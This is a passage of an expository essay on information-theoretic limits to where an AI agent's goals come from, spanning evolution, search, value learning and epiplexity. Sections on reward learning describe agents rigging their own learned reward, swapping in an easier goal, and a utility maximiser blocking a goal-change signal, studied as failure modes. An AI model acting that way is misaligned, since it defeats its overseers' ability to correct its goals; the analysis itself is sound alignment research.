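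His own simulation did not support this. Wei Dai, who rewrote the program, reported that the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the mutation rate would quadruple it. If that held generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful. The mistake seems to have been inferring "one death, one mutation" from "one mutation, one death". Animals that die without reproducing tend to carry more harmful mutations than average, so a single death can remove many. Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to cite his specific calculation, though he still thought a gain of around one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

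David MacKay showed in 1999 why sex might make so much difference. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √G bits with recombination.

The larger figure comes from the spread of fitness among the offspring. If a genome has a hundred million positions and each is good or bad at random, the average genome has fifty million good ones, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or about 4,000 good positions in this case. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes and restores much of the spread, so the next round of selection can make a similar gain. Without recombination, good mutations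 that arise in separate lines of descent cannot come together in one animal.

MacKay's result is compatible with the chain-rule limit. Selection can add thousands of bits while keeping half the population because the evaluator accepts or rejects every animal, and choosing 5,000 survivors from 10,000 offspring can carry almost 10,000 bits. Recombination lets a single genome combine information from many of these decisions.

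Worden replies that MacKay's model describes no real organism. He objects to counting good positions as information, since no observer could pick them out, but his main objection is to adding up their effects. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any of its enzymes fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. But replacing the sum with a product does not by itself restore Worden's limit, because survival in MacKay's model depends only on an animal's rank, and a product of positive factors ranks animals in the same order as the sum of the factors' logarithms. Worden has a stronger case when the value of one change depends on which others are present, or when useful mutations are rare. He concedes, though, that his 1995 derivation was not rigorous, so neither his figure nor MacKay's is a settled speed limit for real species.

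Even the slow rate of 1 bit per generation leaves room for a lot of goal content, since a hundred million generations would supply 12.5 megabytes. The limit is tighter for recent changes. Worden expects the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation, and two million years contain about 100,000 twenty-year human generations. On his account, all the unlearned differences between our drives and those of our ancestors two million years ago would have to fit into about 12 kilobytes of new genetic design.

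### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

An evaluator can supply information that its designer never thought about. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one. He used a chip that software can rewire internally, and limited the search to a 100-cell corner of it. A computer generated random configurations, loaded each one onto the chip, measured how well the resulting circuit distinguished the tones, and bred new configurations from the best.

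The search found a circuit that worked without a clock, the regular timing signal that coordinates most digital circuits. Some of the cells it depended on had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They must have influenced the rest by some physical route outside the chip's digital design. The circuit also worked less well when he loaded the same configuration onto a different part of the chip.

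Neither the generator nor the scoring rule described these physical effects. The search could use them because Thompson tested the candidates on a real chip, so the scores depended on everything about the chip that affected the output. The evaluator was the scoring rule and the hardware together. If he had tested the candidates in a simulation of ideal digital components, the search could not have found or used these effects.

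The number of bits in an evaluator's written instructions does not set the limit on what the evaluator can add to an agent's goals. A short rule such as "keep the agents that do best in this building" can pass on a lot of information about the building. Some of that information may concern accidental features, such as a door that sticks, and an agent could come to value something that was useful only because of those features.

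### No free lunch

Verdicts on the candidates a search has tried help it only if they also help predict how untried candidates will score. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorems cover the case where they don't. The theorems show that all search methods that never repeat a candidate perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

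For example, suppose an evaluator marks each of the four open goals good or bad. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of marks. If all 16 are equally likely, knowing the marks on two goals doesn't help predict the other two. Any method that tries two different goals will then find at least one good goal in 12 of the 16 cases, whichever two it tries, even if it uses the first result to choose the second.

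In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), Dembski and Marks argued more broadly that a search does no better on average than random search unless it uses information about the target or the structure of the search space. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they added that this information must come from somewhere, and that we can treat finding a good search as a search in its own right. William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer, and he had earlier used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against Darwinian evolution.

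Dembski and Marks measure assistance as active information, the base-2 logarithm of a search's probability of success divided by that of a blind search. In the running example, a blind guess among eight goals succeeds with probability 1/8. The first digit raises this to 1/4, which is 1 bit of active information, and the judge's two answers raise it to 1, for a total of 3 bits. Unlike mutual information, active information can be negative. It is minus infinity for the agent that always adopts the opposite of the target, because that agent never succeeds.

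*The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves a conservation result for a version of this measure. At most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of possible search strategies have an advantage of b bits or more. For an advantage of 10 bits, that is at most one strategy in 1,024, so a strategy picked at random, without knowledge of the problem, is unlikely to be that good.

These results agree with the accounting for generators and evaluators: if a search reliably finds a target, something in it must depend on that target. The dispute is over what else follows. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, concluded that Dembski's argument from the theorems has no relevance to evolutionary biology. Averaging over all possible score assignments treats a genome's fitness as unrelated to that of genomes one letter different. But real offspring resemble their parents, and most small genetic changes do not turn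 a healthy animal into a random collection of parts.

The geneticist Joe Felsenstein traced this regularity to physics. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument*, a 2015 post on the blog The Panda's Thumb, quotes his argument that distant things interact only weakly, so fitness varies much more smoothly from one genome to the next than it would if it were assigned at random. The post also quotes a reply from the other side of the debate accepting that this smoothness would supply some active information. That concession allows the assistance to come from ordinary physical law. The theorems do not explain why physical laws are regular, and they do not show that anyone designed the evaluator.

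The same objection applies outside biology. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn well when the data are simple. An agent searching for a goal could benefit in the same way if similar goals tend to receive similar scores. If a judge approves of one way of helping people, similar ways are worth trying next. But a preference for simplicity doesn't help the agent find a target with no simple pattern, such as the last two digits of the running example, so the agent still needs the judge's answers for those.

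### How much an agent must know to reach a goal

Another group of theorems connects information with success in the world. It is easy to mistake them for limits on where goals come from. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved the best known of them for control systems, in a paper of 2004. Let X be the state of the environment before the agent acts, and let A be the action. The agent tries to make the final state more predictable, that is, to reduce its entropy. If ΔH is the reduction it achieves, then

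ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A).

ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction any agent could achieve, from any starting distribution, without observing the state. Each further bit of reduction requires at least one bit of information about the environment.

Suppose a dial is equally likely to point to 0, 1, 2 or 3, and an agent can turn it by any number of places. If the agent cannot see the dial, every position remains equally likely however far the agent turns it, so ΔH_blind is zero. If the agent sees only whether the dial is in the lower or upper half, it can always move the dial into the lower half, using 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. If it sees the exact position, it can always turn the dial to 0, using 2 bits of information to remove 2 bits of entropy.

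An agent that wanted the dial at 3 would also need 2 bits. The bound depends on how predictable the result is, not on which result the agent prefers. It would be the same whether the agent inherited its preference for 3, chose it by tossing coins or learned it from a judge.

An extension posted online in 2026 adds the goal to the formula as a distribution over outcomes and measures how far the actual outcomes diverge from it. This covers goals that call for variety, as in poker, where a player who always responds to a hand the same way is easy to exploit. If an agent gets closer to the goal distribution than any agent without access to the environment's state could, it must have a corresponding amount of information about that state, up to a correction term.

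The extension can detect knowledge that the original theorem misses. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, and an agent wants to go out with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it doesn't. If it can't check the weather, it can only guess. An agent that gets this right 99% of the time must have at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather. The Touchette–Lloyd bound isn't useful here, because a blind agent can make the outcome perfectly predictable by always staying at home. The extension avoids this problem by comparing agents on how well they achieve the goal. But it still takes the goal distribution as given, so it doesn't explain why the agent wants to stay dry.

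Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, show the separation between knowledge and goals in an environment with n states and m actions, where every possible rule for how actions change the state is equally likely at first. They prove that a fixed policy that is optimal for some reward reveals exactly n log m bits about the environment, whatever the reward is, as long as it is not the same everywhere. In a building with ten rooms and four possible moves, that makes 20 bits, whether the agent wants to reach the kitchen or stay out of it.

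## What an agent can add by learning what to value

A designer who cannot write down the right goal can build an agent that tries to learn it. The motive, as Soares explains in *The Value Learning Problem*, is that a machine acts as programmed, and its program may poorly match its designers' intentions. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes an agent that assigns a probability to each utility function in a pool and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in.

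In the running example, the pool is the four goals that begin with 1, each with probability 1/4. Suppose a judge who is wrong one time in ten tells the agent that the second digit is 0. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by the chance that the judge would give this answer if that goal were the right one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The probabilities of 100 and 101 rise to 0.45 each, and those of 110 and 111 fall to 0.05 each. The entropy drops from 2 bits to about 1.47, so the answer provided about 0.53 bits of information, the same amount as when this judge guided a search.

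The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions while it is still unsure. *Value learners & wireheading* restates Dewey's rule in plain words. The agent looks through every possible future history, meaning the full record of its actions and observations, and weights each one by how likely it is and by how good the utility functions it would then believe in would rate it. In symbols, the value of an action a is

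Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(U | h) U(h),

where the first sum runs over histories h and the second over the utility functions U in the pool.

Suppose achieving the target is worth 1, achieving anything else is worth 0, and each question to a reliable judge subtracts 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.25, asking one question first is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and asking two is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The agent therefore asks both questions, although nobody gave it a separate desire to learn.

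This works because the agent rates each future by the probabilities it would have in that future. An agent that used its present probabilities instead could prefer not to learn what to value, as Armstrong (2015) shows in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. The agent in his example thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask first which is right. Under the rule above, asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, while not asking is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, because its best option is then to cause three deaths. But if the agent rates its later actions by its present probabilities, asking is worth only 1, so it prefers not to ask. Armstrong adds that Dewey's paper mixes the two versions, because it does not distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent.

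### Whether the goal has grown

After the agent has heard both answers and settled on 101, it pursues something more specific than before. It now prefers 101 to 100, whereas it used to be indifferent between them. In this sense its goal has gained 2 bits.

In another sense nothing about the goal has changed. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that we can replace any such learner with an agent that behaves the same way by maximising one fixed utility function. This function, which is set before the first question, gives each complete history the average of its scores under the utility functions the learner would believe in at the end of that history. On this description the agent always wanted "whatever the judge's answers indicate" and has only learned more about the world.

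We need the agent's current specific goal to predict its next action, and the fixed rule to predict whether it will accept a correction tomorrow, because the rule determines what it will treat as evidence. Under either description, the 2 bits came from the judge, and the chain-rule limit for search applies with observations in place of verdicts.

### Goals outside the pool

Bayes' rule only multiplies and rescales probabilities, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, likewise start their agent with probabilities over a fixed class of utility functions.

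Suppose the pool contains 100, 110 and 111, but the designer left out the target, 101. The judge says that the second digit is 0 and the third is 1. If the agent trusts the judge completely, every goal in the pool is impossible, and applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. If it assumes that each answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong, it gives 100 and 111 about 47% each and 110 about 5%. If the judge keeps repeating the same answers, the agent will approach an even split between 100 and 111. Both are wrong, but an agent with a pool that also included 101 could have identified the target from the same evidence.

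A designer can make the pool enormous. Armstrong notes that the agent need not store the individual utility functions, as long as it can calculate or estimate their weighted sum. In principle, the pool could include every goal that a program can express, with a starting probability of about 2⁻ᵏ for a goal that takes k bits to describe. The agent could then learn any of these goals, but it would need about k bits of evidence to single one out. To use that evidence, it would also need a starting program that specifies how likely each observation is under each goal.

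Another way around the problem is to let an outside signal replace the agent's utility function. Armstrong describes an agent that maximises one utility function, u, until the signal arrives, and another, v, afterwards. The designer need not have thought of v in advance. Ordinarily, a u-maximiser would try to block the signal. To prevent this, the design compensates the agent at the moment of change by adding the u-score it expected if the change failed and deducting the v-score it expects now that the change has succeeded. The agent then has no reason to block the signal or to bring it about. Whoever sends the signal supplies all the content of v. One drawback is that, before the change, the agent would give up any amount of v for slightly more u.

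*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies agents who are unsure about the nature and scope of their values. It proves that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. This gives an agent a reason to refine its values but does not establish where the refined content comes from.

### Goals that point outside the agent

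A designer can also specify a goal by telling the agent where to find it. *Superintelligence 21* compares this to wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs. Her needs define what you want to do, even before you know what they are, so you can act on your best guess while you learn more.

The instruction "Do what the letter in the envelope asks." has 40 characters, or 320 bits at eight bits per character. The letter could be as long as a book, and an agent that read it would gain a book's worth of goal content from it by observation. A short pointer can therefore bring in any amount of content, because its length limits only the description of where to look.

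Learning from observation also lets a pointer get past the limit that Marklund and colleagues proved for a designer who sends a fixed-length message. If the message tells the agent to study the designer, later observations can keep adding goal content beyond what the message carried.

A pointer can also fail to refer to what its author meant. Armstrong and colleagues note that an agent that learns by asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", and it may need them again if its concepts change. A pointer to what a person would want after long reflection also requires someone or something to compute what that is.

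What the pointer refers to may also change. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers a utility function based on human values and doubts that it would settle as the agent's history grew, because humanity evolves. An agent that wants what a person wanted last Monday has something fixed to learn about, but one that wants whatever she wants at each moment may never finish learning and can also influence what she wants.

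### When the agent can affect what it learns

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the danger with an envelope. If the agent's goal is to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that function is. But if the goal is to maximise whatever reward function will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the function itself.

In this theory, a reward function scores each complete history, so it serves as a utility function. A reward-learning process is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history. The theory defines two ways such a process can be safe from the agent's influence.

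A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the expected learned reward. This expectation is the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. It must be the same for every policy the agent could follow, both at the start and from any later point.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if it learns facts about the environment. There must be a fixed rule P(R | μ) that assigns probabilities to reward functions R in each possible environment μ, and the process must satisfy

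P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

with the sum running over environments. The history h then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether the child is learning anything depends on what the parents would say.

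- If the parents always agree, and are equally likely to say either, the process is uninfluenceable. There is a fact about which career they favour, and asking either parent reveals it.
- If their answers are independent, the process is unriggable, since either parent gives a 50% chance of each career. It is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child's goal depends on whom it asks, so no rule can attach one career to that world.
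- If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable. The child picks a goal by picking a parent.

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother because doing so leads to the goal with the higher score. Her answer provides zero bits of information, since the child could already predict it with certainty. The content of the new goal comes from the child's own preference for a high score, even though the child appears from the outside to be learning from a parent.

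The child will do this even if asking the mother loses it 1 point under both reward functions. It still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 from asking the father. Yet under either reward function, banker or doctor, asking the father would score 1 point more. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent do it.

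### How the two properties are related

In an uninfluenceable process, the average learned reward depends only on what the environment is probably like. The agent's choice of policy doesn't change that, so every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

The converse holds only in a weaker form. Given an unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The construction may need a larger set of possible environments and new reward functions. For the parents with independent answers, it assigns 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function to the world where both say banker, and half of each function to a world where they disagree. Once the mother has said banker, those two worlds are equally likely, and their average is exactly the banker function.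 But the child never considered a goal that penalises success as a doctor, so the theorem does not show that the original child was discovering a fact about which career was right.

An unriggable process can still let an agent swap its goal for an easier one. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its reward function rewards a win for that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing is much easier than winning.

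Armstrong had met the same problem in 2015. His first rule, which he called conservation of expected ethics, was that no action should change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. He then found that an agent could follow this rule and still avoid being told "the moral value is the hard one", because that statement links values to facts without favouring either value overall. He therefore proposed requiring that the expected probability stay the same given any fact. The swap in the chess example breaks this stronger rule because, given that the coin lands heads, it changes the probability that the agent wants white to win from 1 to 0. Armstrong was unsure how to build an agent that follows the stronger rule, and thought the rule might be too strong to be useful.

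Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a 4-by-3 grid. Money gives 10 points under the banker function, a stethoscope gives 1 point under the doctor function, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The father stands one square from the start and the mother stands two squares away. An agent that asks neither parent remains evenly divided between the careers. The comparison agent is a counterfactual learner, whose goal is whatever it would have learned by following a default policy. The default policy here is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal.

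| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Score it expects | Its score under the correct goal | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
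| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The ordinary learner's goal changes only when it hears the answer. This is why it wastes four turns in the first row on a question whose answer is certain, and why it avoids the question in the second row.

A counterfactual of this kind can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, but the designer has to choose the default policy and specify it properly. That choice determines which fact the agent's goal refers to. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A designer who wants to keep correcting the agent therefore has to give up some protection against rigging.

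### What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves open

An agent whose goal is "what this person wants" has to infer her wants from something it can observe. Inverse reinforcement learning is the main family of methods for doing this from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what these methods could achieve if the observer already knew what the person would do in every situation.

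They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. A man who always takes the stairs may like stairs and act sensibly, hate stairs and reliably do the opposite of what he wants, or want nothing at all and climb them out of habit. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, given the right planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function.

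In the running example, suppose a person has one of the eight goals and her behaviour spells out 101. If the observer knows that she is competent, the behaviour gives all 3 bits about her goal. If she is equally likely to be competent or to reverse every digit, both 101 and 010 remain possible, and the behaviour gives 2 bits. If every possible planner is equally likely, the behaviour gives none. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the observer already knows everything she would do.

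This is worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. Rescaling a reward function is harmless, and an observer who sees optimal behaviour in enough environments can tell apart reward functions that look the same in one of them. If the planner is unknown, the observer may have to act knowing almost nothing about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an agent then does, there is some possible reward function under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

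Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its algorithmic complexity. By that measure, the simplest explanation need not be the right one, for two reasons. The first is that the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so any correct pair of planner and reward function takes at least about as many bits to describe as the behaviour itself. Hardly any more bits are needed to describe a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the observed behaviour, or a person whose only desire is to do, at each moment, exactly what she does.

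The second reason is that reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour the same and adds only a small constant to the length of the description. An agent therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They don't prove this, but they point to how much detail such an explanation needs. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, an observer who relies on simplicity can't rule out the reversed goal.

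### The assumptions that fill the gap

Observers get further by assuming something about the planner. A common assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often, according to

P(tea) / P(coffee) = exp(β (R(tea) − R(coffee))),

where β measures how reliably a person follows her preferences. If she chooses tea nine times out of ten, the difference in reward is ln 9 / β, or about 2.2/β. If β is known, this fixes the difference exactly. If the observer knows only that β is positive, it fixes which drink she prefers. But if β could be negative, the same choices might mean that she prefers coffee and keeps getting it wrong. The choices themselves cannot rule this out.

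Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort normative, because they concern what counts as acting reasonably. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. The agreement is only partial, since Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour in a 1984 study they cite.

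Asking people what they want still requires such assumptions. Speech is also behaviour, and an agent that treats an answer as evidence assumes that the speaker is sincere and knows what she wants. In the accounting of sources, these assumptions belong to the agent's starting program. Ruling out a person who always does the opposite of what she wants takes 1 bit in the running example, but an accurate account of human biases might take a great many.

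Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem is not hopeless, and suggest looking for weak assumptions that are enough when combined with plenty of data. They mention one attempt in which a flexible model of the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to a systematically irrational agent. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that the observed choices are rational, and also uses comparisons of one value at a time, such as which of two routes is more efficient. Several functions can still represent the same value system, but this ambiguity is harmless for the options being compared because the functions all rank them identically.

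*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a correct utility function would still leave out something important. The function represents which outcomes a person prefers, and perhaps by how much, but not why. Suppose a woman walks to work, and an agent correctly infers that she prefers this to taking the bus. If the bus becomes free, the agent needs to know whether she was walking for the exercise or to save the fare in order to tell whether she would still prefer to walk. A utility function that covered free buses would include that preference, but one learned only from her past choices may not.

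### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Even with the right assumptions, the content of a goal has to reach the agent through some channel. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much communication this can take when there are many people, AI systems and objectives.

The model has N agents and M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state in a finite list. The agents start with different beliefs about which state holds, and exchange messages until, for every objective, any two of them expect nearly the same score (within ε, with probability above 1 − δ). The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact. Nayebi chose these favourable conditions so that a difficulty found in the model would also be expected in practice.

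He proves that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this figure, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. With 10 objectives, 5 agents and ε = 1/1,024, it comes to 10 × 25 × 10 = 2,500, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

A stronger bound brings in the number of states, D, and the distance between the agents' starting beliefs, ν:

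M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)).

It applies to a narrower class of methods, in which each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor. The agents must also first reach shared starting beliefs by a particular procedure, and their initial knowledge must have a special structure. If twenty yes-or-no features describe a state, D is about a million. With ν = 0.5 and the same 10 objectives and 5 agents, the figure rises to about 131 million, again multiplied by a constant.

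Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable and that designers should look for a small set of values people can agree on. The general bound supports a weaker claim, because it grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, M. The communication required grows exponentially if M does, but the theorem does not show that human values involve such growth. If a few underlying concerns explain most of what people want, M could be small. The bounds are also worst cases, so some sets of objectives may need much less communication.

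For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi gives an example with two agents and one objective in which the upper bound on his method's running time exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. That bound applies only to his method, and another might be far faster. He has firmer evidence that rare cases require many samples. For methods that work by sampling one another's beliefs, he constructs cases in which two agents whose beliefs differ by ν need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin. If a dangerous situation accounts for a one-in-a-million difference in their beliefs, they need about a million samples.

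The objectives in this model are fixed from the start, and the messages bring the agents' expectations about them closer together, so reaching agreement also differs from learning a new final goal. Two agents can meet the standard for agreement while both expect the wrong score.

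## What long computation can add

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero to play chess, shogi and Go. The program reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, with no human games to study. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the learning algorithm is also short. Yet the trained network has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, which hold knowledge of openings, tactics and the value of each piece in different positions. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where this information came from.

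AlphaZero learned from the results of its games, which its own program worked out from the rules, without an outside evaluator. Its training was therefore a closed process, like the search by an agent that scores candidate goals with a rule it already contains.

By the standard measures of information, the network gains almost nothing from training. Computers usually generate random numbers from a seed, a short string of digits that determines all the rest. The earlier bound on deterministic programs therefore limits the network's algorithmic complexity to about the combined length of the training program, the seed and the step count, all of which are short. The network's Shannon entropy is zero if the seed is fixed, because training then has only one possible outcome, and at most 128 bits if the seed is a random 128-bit string.

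Training also adds no mutual information with the best moves, because the rules already determine the best move in every position. A short program called minimax can find that move by working backwards from every way the game could end, so a reasoner with unlimited time would have nothing left to learn once it knew the rules. But minimax's running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no real player can use it for a whole game of chess. AlphaZero is like the earlier agent that held two digits of its goal in scrambled form, but on a much larger scale.

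### Objects that take a long time to make

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring an object by the time it takes to compute it from a concise description. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) define the logical depth of a string, at significance level b, as the shortest time in which a b-incompressible program can compute it. A program is b-incompressible if it can't be compressed by more than b bits. When a string has a much shorter description, this rules out a program that stores the whole string and prints it.

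A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because it can't be compressed much and a program that stores it can print it quickly. AlphaZero's network is probably deep, because its only known short description is the training program, which ran for thousands of hours on specialised chips. But nobody can rule out a faster program of similar length.

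Under Bennett's slow-growth law, as stated in *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Roughly, this is because a quick recipe for the starting object, followed by a quick process, would be a quick recipe for the result.

Bennett (1994) gives the example of a bottle of sterile nutrient. A few bacteria added to the bottle will soon multiply, but the nutrient will not turn into bacteria by itself. Bennett attributes this to the slow-growth law, which would allow life to arise over geological time but not overnight. The added bacteria avoid this limit because they are already deep and only have to copy themselves. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't explain the difference, because the change from nutrient to bacteria lowers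 free energy whether or not bacteria are already present.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that rewrites itself. An agent made only of shallow material is very unlikely to reach a deep goal in a brief rewrite. If it suddenly displays one, it almost certainly already contained that goal or something close to it, or received it from outside. This is hard to use as a practical test because no general method can calculate an object's depth. Depth also measures computation time, so it does not show how many bits a goal contains or whether they relate to the target.

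### Information that a limited reasoner can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, return to bits but restrict who is counting them. They start from a predictive family F, the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. The observer's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the average surprise under the best rule in the family:

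H_F(Y | X) = min over f in F of E[log₂ 1/f(Y | X)].

Here f(Y | X) is the probability that the rule gives to the true value of Y, and E means the average. If H_F(Y) is the uncertainty of an observer who has not seen X, the usable information is

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X).

If the family contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose an agent stores the second digit of its goal as a pair of digits. One comes from a coin toss, and the other matches it if the goal's digit is 0 and differs from it if the goal's digit is 1. The part of the agent that chooses its actions can read only one stored digit at a time. Neither digit alone gives any information about the goal's digit, so the pair provides 0 bits of usable information. If the agent compares the two digits and stores the result, the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays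 at 1 bit throughout.

Xu and colleagues' main example is an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power can learn as much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but one who cannot break the code learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. It would be more accurate to say that usable information is a different quantity, to which the inequality does not apply.

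The inequality still sets a ceiling. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is zero when X and Y are independent, so no amount of computing can extract knowledge of a target from an unrelated starting state. We can go further if the observer's family includes the best guess available without any evidence. The restricted observer then begins with the same uncertainty as an unrestricted one, and the evidence cannot help it more. For a target V and an agent that goes from G₀ to G₁ in a closed process, this gives

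I_F(G₁ → V) ≤ I(V; G₁) ≤ I(V; G₀).

Thinking can therefore make some or all of the information an agent already had about the target usable. It can also mislead in individual cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the version of this measure for individual examples is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring its input.

### Separating structure from apparent randomness

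Finzi and colleagues object that usable information limits the time needed to apply a prediction rule but not the time needed to find it. Their main concern is that it measures how well an observer can predict something, but not how much the observer had to learn to do so. This concern applies to AlphaZero, whose network is interesting because of how much information it contains.

Their measure starts from the cost of describing data in two parts. We first send a program that assigns a probability to every possible string, and then send the bits needed to identify the actual string under those probabilities. Let X be a random string of n digits, |P| the length of program P in bits, and T the time the program may take. Let P* be the program that minimises

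|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among all the programs that run within time T. Then

- epiplexity is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best program, and
- time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the average number of bits that the best program leaves unexplained.

For example, a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten have tiny epiplexity, because the best program only has to state the number of tosses and the 90% chance of heads. Their time-bounded entropy is about 469,000 bits, the information still needed to specify which tosses landed tails. A million fair coin tosses also have almost no epiplexity, but their time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. Both quantities are small for alternating 0s and 1s. Ordinary text has far more epiplexity than any of these, because predicting it well requires knowledge of grammar, facts and styles of writing.

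Both quantities depend on the time allowed. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) notes that epiplexity measures how much structure is available in principle, but not what is irreversibly used up in acquiring it in a finite time.

### A 128-bit seed and a million digits

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. Let ε be the generator's weakness, meaning the largest difference between how often any fast test accepts its output and how often the same test accepts real coin tosses. For a generator G that turns k random digits U_k into n digits, Finzi and colleagues prove that

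n − 2 − nε < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c

and

S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε.

"Poly" means that the observer's running time may grow only as fast as some fixed power of the length, and c is a constant.

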